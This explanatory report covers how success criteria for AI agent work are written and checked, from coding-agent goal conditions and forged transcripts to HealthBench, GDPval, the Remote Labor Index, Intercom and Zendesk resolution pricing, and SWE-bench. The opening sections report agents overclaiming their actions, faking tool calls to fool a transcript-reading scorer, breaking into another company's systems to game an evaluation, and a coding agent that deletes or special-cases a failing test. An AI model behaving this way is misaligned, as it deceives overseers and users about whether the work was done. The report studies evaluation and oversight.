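An unchecked claim goes beyond what the agent has tested, though it may turn out to be true. Another agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. The test result was accurate, but it didn't cover the real program, and the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

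A report is knowingly false if the agent has the correct information, uses it and still writes the opposite. This is hard to prove, because a transcript shows what information the model had but not what it used when writing the report. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an overclaim as a report that the agent's own record contradicts, whatever the reason. An agent that claims to have read forty files after opening thirty may have lost track, or it may have learned in training that graders prefer reports that sound complete. Smyth and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible but did not test it. They cite OpenAI's view that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

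Forged records are better evidence of intent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A developer who sets a `/goal` to fix a few tests is unlikely to encounter anything like this, but a grader that sees only the transcript cannot detect a convincing forgery.

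The remedies differ too. Rerunning a check will expose many honest mistakes, and asking for the command and its full output will expose many unchecked claims. To guard against forgery, the developer needs a record that the agent can't write to, such as the log of a separate test server.

### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose a website accepts expired login sessions, and one of the twelve tests in its `test/auth` folder fails as a result. The developer's first attempt is `/goal get login working`, which gives the grader no way to tell when the work is finished. Anthropic recommends naming a measurable end state, a way to prove it and any constraints that matter. OpenAI's guide adds, among other things, what the agent should do if it gets stuck. The developer rewrites the condition:

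> All tests in `test/auth` pass, as shown by the full output and exit code 0 of `npm test -- test/auth`, run after the last edit. No file outside `src/auth` and `test/auth` changes, as shown by `git diff --stat main`. If this is not possible within 20 turns, stop and report what is blocking it.

The first command runs the tests, and an exit code of 0 means none failed. The second lists the files that differ from the main version of the code. The developer lets the agent work in the test folder so it can add tests.

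The agent deletes the failing test. The other eleven pass, the command exits 0 and every changed file is in a permitted folder. The condition is met, but the website still accepts expired sessions. The grader may well detect the deletion in the transcript, but the condition doesn't forbid it.

The developer can add that the agent must not delete, skip or edit any existing test. The agent could then write code that rejects only the one expired session used in the test. All twelve tests would pass and the old tests would be intact, but every other expired session would still work. Someone who read the code change would probably spot the trick at once.

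Trail of Bits deals with such shortcuts by asking Codex, before a run, how a lazy model might satisfy the goal, and then rewriting the goal to rule those methods out. The engineers repeat this as they discover new shortcuts. But longer conditions can make the results worse. When they asked for both bugs and thorough coverage of the zlib compression library, Codex concentrated on coverage and found bugs poorly. They got better results by giving each part of the code to a separate session with a single goal. For bugs in the Rust compiler, they also had two different models check each candidate, and a person checked those that passed before anyone reported them.

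## Professionals as authors and as reviewers: HealthBench, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

A developer who sets a condition for a coding agent usually knows the code, but someone who asks a model about chest pain or orders drawings of a new bathroom often can't tell good work from bad, so their own criteria wouldn't protect them much. Researchers have turned to professionals to judge such work. Physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, and a model applies them. For GDPval, professionals compare finished pieces of work without knowing who made them. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a client would accept a freelance project.

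### Physicians write the criteria, a model marks

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 unique criteria, and Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians were involved. Each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever. A physician writing the rubric might award 8 points to a response that tells the parent to seek medical care the same day, and deduct 6 if it suggests aspirin. If no criterion mentions doses, a response that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol loses no points for it.

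To check whether the grader marks as a physician would, OpenAI collected 60,896 physicians' grades for 29,511 answers, or about two for each answer. The physicians used 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on 3,000 of these answers. The usual grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 on a measure called macro-F1, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.709.

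An F1 score combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that physicians agree with and the share of physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for "not met", and a perfect score is 1. Averaging the two scores makes lenient graders easier to detect. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians mark about 76% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them about 76% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

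The check covers only those 34 criteria, and physicians wrote most of the others each for a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's summaries, 85% of the 41,180 marks were on conversation-specific criteria, for which the check provides no evidence. The grader may do better on those because they are narrower. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) ranked two AI systems and human physicians on ten scenarios, each played by two patient actors. Total scores on case-specific criteria put them in nearly the same order with either actor (a rank correlation of 0.915), while several broad ratings were less stable.

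Physicians also disagree with each other. When two physicians gave different marks, OpenAI's check keeps both, so no grader can reach a perfect score of 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* divided the variation in physicians' marks among possible causes. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes variation from physicians reading a particular case differently, or marking it differently than they would have on another day. Because the statistical model has no term for the answer, this share also includes real differences in quality between the answers, and so overstates the disagreement. The 2.4% still suggests that replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would do little to reduce the disagreement.

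The choice of physicians can still affect how accurate a grader appears. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 marks. One group was mostly residents and the other mostly attending physicians. The benchmark's grading model had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

### Professionals compare finished work in GDPval

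GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable. The researchers used 220 of the tasks for the main comparisons.

Other experts in the same occupation read the request, rank unlabeled deliverables and explain their choice. They can weigh style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the experts used detailed rubrics, so they may have had criteria to start from. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Disagreement among the experts produces a middling win rate.

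When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* gives later scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. In April, according to ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI, GPT-5.5 출시…앤트로픽과 정면 비교 승부*, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor did, but that gain can't be converted to the original GDPval scale.

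Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. They gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H and A is then

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Two experts' agreement is 0.5 if one prefers the model's work and the other calls it a tie, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. The automated grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%.

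The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because two graders choosing at random among the three options would already reach about 56% (nearer 50% if ties were rare). Measured from 56%, the experts get roughly a third of the way to full agreement and the automated grader about a quarter. The automated grader also had to skip 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they need internet access. OpenAI made the grader public but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

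A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. The researchers therefore asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", such as for a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

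### Would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered.

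The Remote Labor Index researchers first tried a rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, where the requirements are hard to write down. So they dropped the rubrics and had evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI's work passes only if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would probably accept it. Three evaluators judge each project independently and give written reasons, and the majority decides. The researchers then audit every pass, because the score is so low that a few wrong passes would distort it.

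Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025, passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. When evaluators judged which of two AI deliverables was better, or whether they were equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on whether projects pass to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

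In July 2026, Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.33% and GPT-5.5 with 6.25%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could judge the other 22.

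Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newer limits as $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and describes a second agent that criticizes each draft until it approves one or the money runs out. The researchers set the limits so that few projects would exhaust them, so the critic probably approved a large share of the work. Human evaluators still rejected at least 84% of each new model's projects.

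The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the evaluators' rate for that model, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice their rate. Its ranking of the models was still close to the evaluators' (rank correlation 0.90). Such a judge can help a laboratory choose between two models, but it would mislead a client checking whether a particular floor plan is usable.

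GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the RLI. In both, people compare the model's work with a professional's, so the way of judging can't explain most of the gap. But the work is very different. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and consist largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many RLI projects require video, sound or 3D models. Whether AI appears to match professionals therefore depends mostly on which professionals the researchers chose.

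### A user's rubric and an outside reviewer

The shop owner who writes three criteria for a price report provides a different kind of protection from the expert who reads a finished report for GDPval.

| | User's rubric, applied by a model | External human review |
|---|---|---|
| When the standard becomes fixed | Before the work starts | Partly on seeing the work |
| Independence from the producer | In Outcomes, the grader and the agent share a model | Good, unless the producer chooses or pays the reviewer |
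| A fault that no criterion names | Leaves the score unchanged | The reviewer can object |
| Consistency | Same wording every time, though marks can vary | Experts agreed 70.8% in GDPval |
| Cost of one check | Fees for the model's use | About $86 in GDPval, at median wages |
| Time for one check | Usually minutes | 11.4 minutes in the RLI, 109 in GDPval |
| Share of work checked | All of it | Usually a sample |
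| Who answers for a wrong verdict | Usually the user who relied on it | The reviewer, if the job makes them responsible |

The RLI has a good example of an unlisted fault. One project's brief called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The picture would have met a criterion such as "includes a photorealistic render of the bathroom". Someone who opened the 3D file could see the problem without having anticipated it.

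That freedom makes things harder for whoever does the work. An agent or a freelancer can aim at a written rubric but can't know what a reviewer will object to, and a reviewer who invents a requirement afterwards may be unfair. Written criteria also help people agree. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the scores of people who applied a rubric correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's. A model's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. (Someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the version without a rubric, which may have lowered the 0.204 figure.) People can therefore be more consistent than GDPval's 70.8% suggests if they all look for the same things, though they then risk all overlooking the same problems.

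The grading in GDPval and RLI is also only partly independent. OpenAI hired the GDPval experts and included its own models in the evaluation. The experts compared deliverables blind, but they could sometimes guess which model had produced one, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name. RLI evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's, so any prejudice against AI work could lower the AI's scores.

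Human reviewers aren't automatically accountable either. A lawyer who signs a contract for a client can lose the client or face a complaint if it contains a fatal error, but a GDPval expert who prefers the same contract loses nothing, and neither does the physician whose criteria overlooked the dose of paracetamol. For that kind of accountability, a company has to give a particular person the authority to reject the work and make them responsible for what they accept.

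Human review is also expensive enough to cancel much of what an agent saves. In GDPval, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes for a task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But someone has to review the result, which takes 109 minutes, and Patwardhan and colleagues assume that this person does the whole task again if the model's version isn't the better one. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

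4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. At a win rate of 85%, the same formula gives about 174 minutes, with most of it spent on review.

### Where human reviewers go wrong

The second opinions on GPT-5's losses suggest how unreliable one expert's verdict can be. If 23% of those ratings reverse the original verdict, a company that rejects an agent's work because of one reviewer's verdict will sometimes discard the better version. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers reduces the effect of one odd opinion but triples the cost.

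Fatigue is harder to measure, because the published agreement figures are averages over all reviews and wouldn't reveal whether people became careless late in a session. At more than an hour each, GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for a single model come to almost a full working year, spread over many experts. Mazeika and colleagues limited the strain by asking evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a pass-or-fail judgment. But the average evaluation took 11.4 minutes, which is very little for a project that took a professional 28.9 hours. That is enough time to notice an eight-second video that should last eight minutes, but perhaps not to find a wrong measurement in a detailed floor plan.

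Reviewers also respond to how the work looks. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude had the higher overall score. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its work, including by checking for correctness and by converting its files to images and inspecting them. The stray black squares that had affected more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points, though some of the gain may come from the correctness checks.

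Professionals seem to care less about appearance when they write criteria in advance. Experts in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance wrote the rubrics for *ProfBench* (2025), and only 3.0% of their criteria concern style. This may be because a polished appearance biases people who see the finished file. But a client who has to present the slides has a legitimate interest in their layout, so the experts may instead have forgotten to ask for it.

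Length can mislead people too, since a long answer looks thorough. GDPval doesn't isolate this effect, and the new prompt for GPT-5 discouraged verbosity. Using a rubric doesn't reliably prevent the problem, as 70% of the HealthBench criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe something the answer should include. A longer answer therefore has more chances to earn points, though also more chances to say something that loses them.

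### Auditing a sample

People can't read everything, so a company can have a model grade all the work and have people review a random sample of what passed, because that is where faults the rubric doesn't list stay hidden.

GDPval suggests a realistic fault rate for an example. GPT-5 lost up to 61% of its comparisons, and experts called about 3% of those losses catastrophic, which comes to nearly 2% of everything it delivered. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, a grader passes all of them, and 2% contain a serious fault. If a person reviews 50 at random, each report has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that the sample contains no faulty report at all is

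0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So more than a third of such audits would find nothing, even with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer notices only 70% of the faults, because they are tired or the report looks good, the chance of finding nothing rises to (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 49%.

The company needs a sample of about 150 reports to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one. Reviewing them takes about 270 hours and costs around $12,900 at GDPval's pace, but takes less than 30 hours at the RLI's pace. If a sample of 50 contains no faulty reports, the company can still be reasonably confident that the fault rate is below about 6%, which may be enough for meeting notes but not for dosage instructions.

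An audit does more to measure a problem than to remove it. On average, a sample of 50 contains one of the 20 faulty reports, and the other 19 remain among the 950 that nobody read. The audit helps more if the company adds the fault to the rubric and has the model grade all 1,000 reports again, though that is harder when the fault is poor design than when it is ignored delivery charges.

The calculation also assumes that the company draws the sample at random from all the work. If all 20 faults are in the 40 reports that involve foreign currency, a sample of 50 will contain only about two of those reports. The company would do better to draw a separate sample from each kind of work and to review all the work that could cause serious harm. Auditing every pass, as the RLI does, takes little work when an agent passes 6 projects out of 240, but at a pass rate of 85% it would mean reviewing 204.

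### Patients, buyers and employers

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria know whether advice is medically sound, but they may not know whether a patient understood it and can afford to follow it. A patient might prefer an answer that explains what to do before the next appointment over one with a more complete list of possible causes. The physicians may well have written criteria about clarity, but they did so on patients' behalf.

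Criteria written by professionals can also serve other professionals' needs. *PRBench* (2025), a legal and financial benchmark whose criteria come from 182 practitioners, has a category for whether another professional could review, reproduce or challenge an answer. Clients benefit from that if they can pay for a second opinion. The finance criteria, though, also cover whether an answer suits an expert or a layperson.

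In GDPval, the reviewers share an occupation with the person who did the work, so no one represents the manager or customer who ordered it. The experts who wrote the tasks also knew what information an agent would need. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. Real customers often leave out such context. The RLI's standard refers to a client, but evaluators have to imagine one, and the project's original buyer doesn't judge the work. The index also excludes tutoring and other work that requires contact with the client, where the buyer's reaction would matter most.

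OpenAI had users help write a newer benchmark of everyday tasks, such as finding a kindergarten after moving. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed about 4,000 people, and about 100 users wrote tasks and rubrics. These users had to show that they were experts or knew what a right answer looked like, which for financial planning meant several years' experience with a financial advisor. This requirement improves the rubrics but excludes people who have never had an advisor and may need the help most.

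At Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, the employer sets the standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the organization's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested those two models and four others, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

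## A vendor that defines success and bills for it: Intercom's Fin

Intercom sells customer-service software, including Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from its buyers' customers. Intercom writes the main criterion for a successful conversation and charges the buyer, usually $0.99, for each conversation that meets it. With Anthropic's Outcomes, by contrast, the user writes the criteria and pays for the computing whether or not the work passes.

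The industry calls this outcome-based pricing. Intercom adopted it for Fin, which it launched in 2023. A case study by Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, explains why. Software companies traditionally charge per seat, or for each employee who uses the product. If Fin worked well, a company with 1,000 service staff might eventually need only 200, so with per-seat pricing Intercom's income would fall as Fin improved. With a fee for every conversation, buyers would have paid for failures too, and in early 2023 many buyers doubted that such agents worked.

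### What counts as a resolution

The basic unit is the resolution. According to Intercom's help page, Fin must first give an actual answer, so a reply to a greeting doesn't count. The customer must then either confirm that Fin's last answer helped, for example by writing "Ok thanks" (a confirmed resolution), or leave without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). Intercom charges the same for both. If the buyer runs Fin inside another company's helpdesk, the customer's silence counts as a resolution after 24 hours, according to the separate help page for Fin.

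| What happens in the conversation | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer, satisfied or frustrated | $0.99 |
| An employee steps in after Fin's answer, though the customer hasn't asked for more help | $0.99 |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | None |
| The customer asks for a person | None, with one exception |
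| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | None |
| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the earlier charge |

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. Phone calls cost $1.99, and the test for charging is looser. A caller has to ask a question and get at least one answer. The call can then end "for any reason", which, read literally, includes a dropped line.

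The exception applies when Fin is set to collect information before it passes a customer on. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying after Fin requests details, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it. On the same page, Intercom tells buyers that they pay nothing if a customer asks for a person at any point.

At an event in May 2025, Intercom misdescribed its rule about employees, announcing that it wouldn't charge if an employee replied after Fin. When bosbeest (2025) praised this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* on Intercom's forum, the company answered that the announcement had been wrong.

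### From resolutions to outcomes

Since March 2026, Intercom has charged for "outcomes", which include resolutions. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) defines an outcome as Fin successfully completing the action the buyer configured it to perform. That action can be a handoff to a person. For example, a buyer might write a procedure in which Fin looks up an order, asks for a photo of the damage and passes the case to an employee. When Fin completes the procedure, the buyer pays $0.99 for the planned handoff.

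An unplanned handoff is still free, and so is one that follows from the buyer's general escalation rules. The charge can therefore depend on where the buyer puts an instruction. For example, if a rule says to send disputed payments to an employee, Intercom charges for the handoff when the rule is part of a procedure but not when it is in the general settings.

Intercom argues that full automation isn't always appropriate, because a company's policy may require an employee to approve a refund or subscription change. Fin saves that employee time by gathering the facts first. This is a fair reason to charge something, but the buyer now pays the full price of a resolution as well as the employee, so the fee no longer shows that Fin handled the case alone.

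Fin also screens sales prospects against criteria the buyer writes. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies a prospect and routes them onward, for example to a call with the sales team, and $0.99 when Fin disqualifies them. The vendor's own agent applies the criteria, and Intercom earns about ten times as much from a borderline prospect if Fin qualifies them.

### What silence can mean

A customer who stops writing may have got what they needed, given up, or decided to phone instead. Intercom treats all three cases alike because its definition measures what the customer did next, not whether the answer was right.

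When a customer gives up and the conversation counts as resolved, the problem is mostly an incomplete rubric. The only criterion is that the customer didn't ask for more help, and that criterion is met. False passes also happen. In a forum thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a consultant called Aleksei O reports that Fin occasionally marked a conversation as resolved while the customer was clearly still struggling. He attributes this to faulty configuration.

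An invented example shows how much can depend on silence. In one month, Fin answers customers in 1,000 conversations. In 250 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, and 400 end in silence. Intercom reports a resolution rate of 65% and charges 650 × $0.99 = $643.50. Suppose that a quarter of the silent customers still had their problem. The true rate is then

(250 + 0.75 × 400) / 1,000 = 55%

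and $99 of the bill paid for 100 unsolved cases. The buyer paid about $1.17 for each problem that Fin really solved.

Resolutions assumed from a customer's silence can make up an even larger share of the bill. Scott (2026) reports in *Building a 1st Time Right Metric* that only 20% of his company's resolutions were confirmed and 80% were assumed, with about 4,500 cases solved by Fin. If the invented company had the same split, 520 of its 650 resolutions would be assumed. If a quarter of those were unsolved, the true resolution rate would be 52%. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the fee as due only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Under that rule, Scott's company would pay for only a fifth of the resolutions it pays for now.

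The quarter is an assumption, and the real share is hard to find. Bosbeest read 16 conversations that Fin had supposedly resolved and judged that 9 were unsolved. That would cut Fin's rate over 40 conversations from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, apparently by mistake). Another buyer, in evidueMaker's thread, audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of wrong resolutions. Neither account comes from a random sample of Fin's buyers, and people with a complaint are more likely to post.

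The two buyers may also mean different things by "solved". Bosbeest objected to counting conversations in which an employee had to reply after Fin. The other buyer says Fin's answers were nearly always good, but the customers hadn't followed them or didn't like them. If Fin correctly tells a customer who wants a refund that the shop doesn't refund opened goods, the shop may consider the case solved while the customer does not. An audit of the transcripts could also miss people who accepted a bad answer and left without complaining.

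Even a confirmation can be wrong, because a customer may say thank you and later find that the solution doesn't work, as Osmundsen (2026) points out in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*.

### Who gains from a resolution

Intercom earns money for each problem Fin solves and bears the cost of failed conversations, so it has a strong reason to make Fin better. A vendor that charged for every conversation could earn just as much from bad answers. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that the whole company now works on raising resolution rates, "because for us to win, our users have to win".

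The definition also rewards anything that stops people from asking again. An agent that made it harder to reach a person, or ended its answers in a tone that discouraged further questions, could earn Intercom more fees without solving more problems. If Intercom tested two versions of Fin and kept the one with the higher resolution rate, it could pick the more discouraging one without intending to.

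Several of Intercom's rules work against this. By default, Fin hands off customers who seem frustrated, and Intercom gives up the fee. Fin can also send a follow-up message after four minutes of inactivity, which gives a silent customer another chance to object. Intercom deducts the fee when customers come back, at least if they return to the same conversation, so a bad answer may earn nothing. A buyer who notices that customers are unhappy can also cancel.

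Buyers also have an incentive to game the criteria. Under the rule that Intercom mistakenly announced in 2025, a buyer could have avoided every charge triggered by a customer not replying by having an employee add a line after Fin's answer. Bosbeest suspected that Intercom dropped the rule because it feared this kind of abuse, but Intercom said only that it had described its billing incorrectly.

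A buyer may also not mind much when a customer gives up. The case costs $0.99 and takes up no employee's time, and the manager who bought Fin can report a high resolution rate. Aleksei O says that at a company where user error or unread documentation caused over half of the cases, he valued keeping people away from the support team more than resolving their cases. So the buyer won't necessarily protect the customer, who has no say in what counts as a resolution.

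### Comparing resolution rates

Zendesk, a competitor, adds a second test. After 72 hours without a reply, a language model checks whether the agent satisfied the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". The buyer should therefore not be charged when a customer plainly gave up.

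In its May 2026 announcement of the scheme, Zendesk says that a dedicated evaluation model independently confirms every resolution the company charges for. The model is separate from the agent, but Zendesk runs both and earns more when the evaluator is lenient. The announcement includes no error rate for the evaluator. Like the grader behind Claude Code's `/goal`, the evaluator reads only the text, so it can't detect whether a promised refund arrived or whether the customer phoned the next day.

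Zendesk's published rate doesn't follow the stricter test. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says that the rate used to include only verified resolutions but has also included contained ones since 18 May, and warns buyers that their rate may rise. Yet Zendesk's guide to the metric, *Automated resolution rate*, advises companies to exclude "contained" interactions in which the user gives up.

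Intercom changed its formula for the resolution rate a few weeks later. Sher explains in *Update to Fin performance metrics* that the rate no longer includes conversations in which Fin was active but had no chance to answer, for instance because a rule sent the customer straight to an employee. In her example, 250 resolutions used to give a rate of 33% and now give 50%, while the bill stays the same. The change is defensible if the aim is to measure how well Fin answers, but Intercom's average of 67%, published in March, uses the old formula and shouldn't be compared with newer figures.

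To see how much the formulas matter, we can assume that the invented month also included 200 conversations in which the agent was active but never got to answer. We can also assume that a Zendesk-style evaluator passes all 550 solved cases and 40 of the 100 unsolved ones.

| Formula | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, since July 2026 | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |
| Fin, before July 2026 | 650 / 1,200 | 54% |
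| Zendesk, since 18 May 2026 | 650 / 1,200 | 54% |
| Zendesk, before 18 May 2026 | 590 / 1,200 | 49% |

The agent did the same work in each row. A buyer who compared a 65% from one vendor with a 54% from the other could not tell from those figures which agent was better.

Another vendor, Sierra, says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it agrees the criteria for each outcome with the client in advance, and that an outcome may be a resolved conversation, a sale or a prevented cancellation. It usually charges nothing if the agent passes the case on. Negotiated criteria give the client more influence than Intercom's standard ones, but they don't necessarily serve the client's customers. For example, Sierra may be paid when its agent stops someone from cancelling a subscription they want to end.

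Eighteen months later, Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) concedes that this kind of pricing is complicated and works only when the software acts largely on its own and clearly caused the result. Otherwise, the vendor and client end up arguing over who deserves the credit. Prevented cancellations seem especially open to dispute, since some of those customers would have stayed anyway.

### What a buyer can check

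Intercom lets buyers open every conversation it charged for. Its *Fin AI Agent report* lists confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, along with a Customer Experience (CX) score that an AI model generates from the conversation. Zendesk (2026) added a similar list of charged cases in May. Buyers can start by reading a random sample of the conversations where the customer stopped replying, which will expose answers that were plainly wrong.

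The CX score has a similar limit, because a customer who gave up without complaining leaves little in the conversation for a model to judge. A buyer could instead survey customers, for example by asking 100 of the 400 silent ones in the invented month whether they still have the problem. If all 100 replied, the result would probably be within about eight percentage points of the truth. In practice many won't reply, and those who do may be the annoyed ones.

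Repeat contact can be measured without customers answering a survey. Intercom already deducts the charge when a customer reopens the same conversation, but not when they email or start a new chat. Osmundsen asked for a report on customers who open a new conversation soon after a resolution, and Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. Contacts outside Intercom still don't appear in its reports.

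To find customers who came back through another channel, a contributor to evidueMaker's thread recommends exporting Fin's resolved conversations and matching them by email address or phone number with records from every other channel. The buyer then counts the customers who got in touch again within 72 hours, repeats the count with a seven-day window, and reads a sample to see whether they returned with the same problem or a new one. In the invented month, this could find the customers who phoned but not those who gave up for good.

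When Fin can issue refunds or change subscriptions, the buyer also needs to check the payment records. Yusef Syed, in the same thread, notes that a customer may leave happy after Fin promises a refund, whether or not the refund went through. He suggests checking each of these conversations against the billing system and flagging those where Fin reported the action as done but the record didn't change.

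## Software tests as success criteria: SWE-bench and METR's time horizons

A programmer can check code by running it, whereas Intercom has to guess from a customer's silence whether an answer worked. An automated test runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. Tests normally give the same result for the same code, cost very little to run, and don't depend on the agent's own report, which may be false. Anthropic recommends fixed checks like these wherever possible, and a model as grader only where they aren't enough.

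A test checks only what its author thought to include. A test that requires an irrelevant detail can fail correct code, and one that omits an important requirement can pass code that nobody should use.

### Where SWE-bench gets its tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents released in 2023, is built from issues that people have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and each fix came in a pull request that also contained tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds only if its change passes every one of a set of tests that it never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and the others already passed and are there to check that the agent hasn't broken code that worked.

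In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one. They found faults in many, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

The people who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and they knew what that fix looked like. The benchmark uses those tests to judge any other fix an AI agent submits, although the people who wrote them weren't trying to define success for an agent.

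### Correct code that fails

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tests were to blame. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person or model.

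| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
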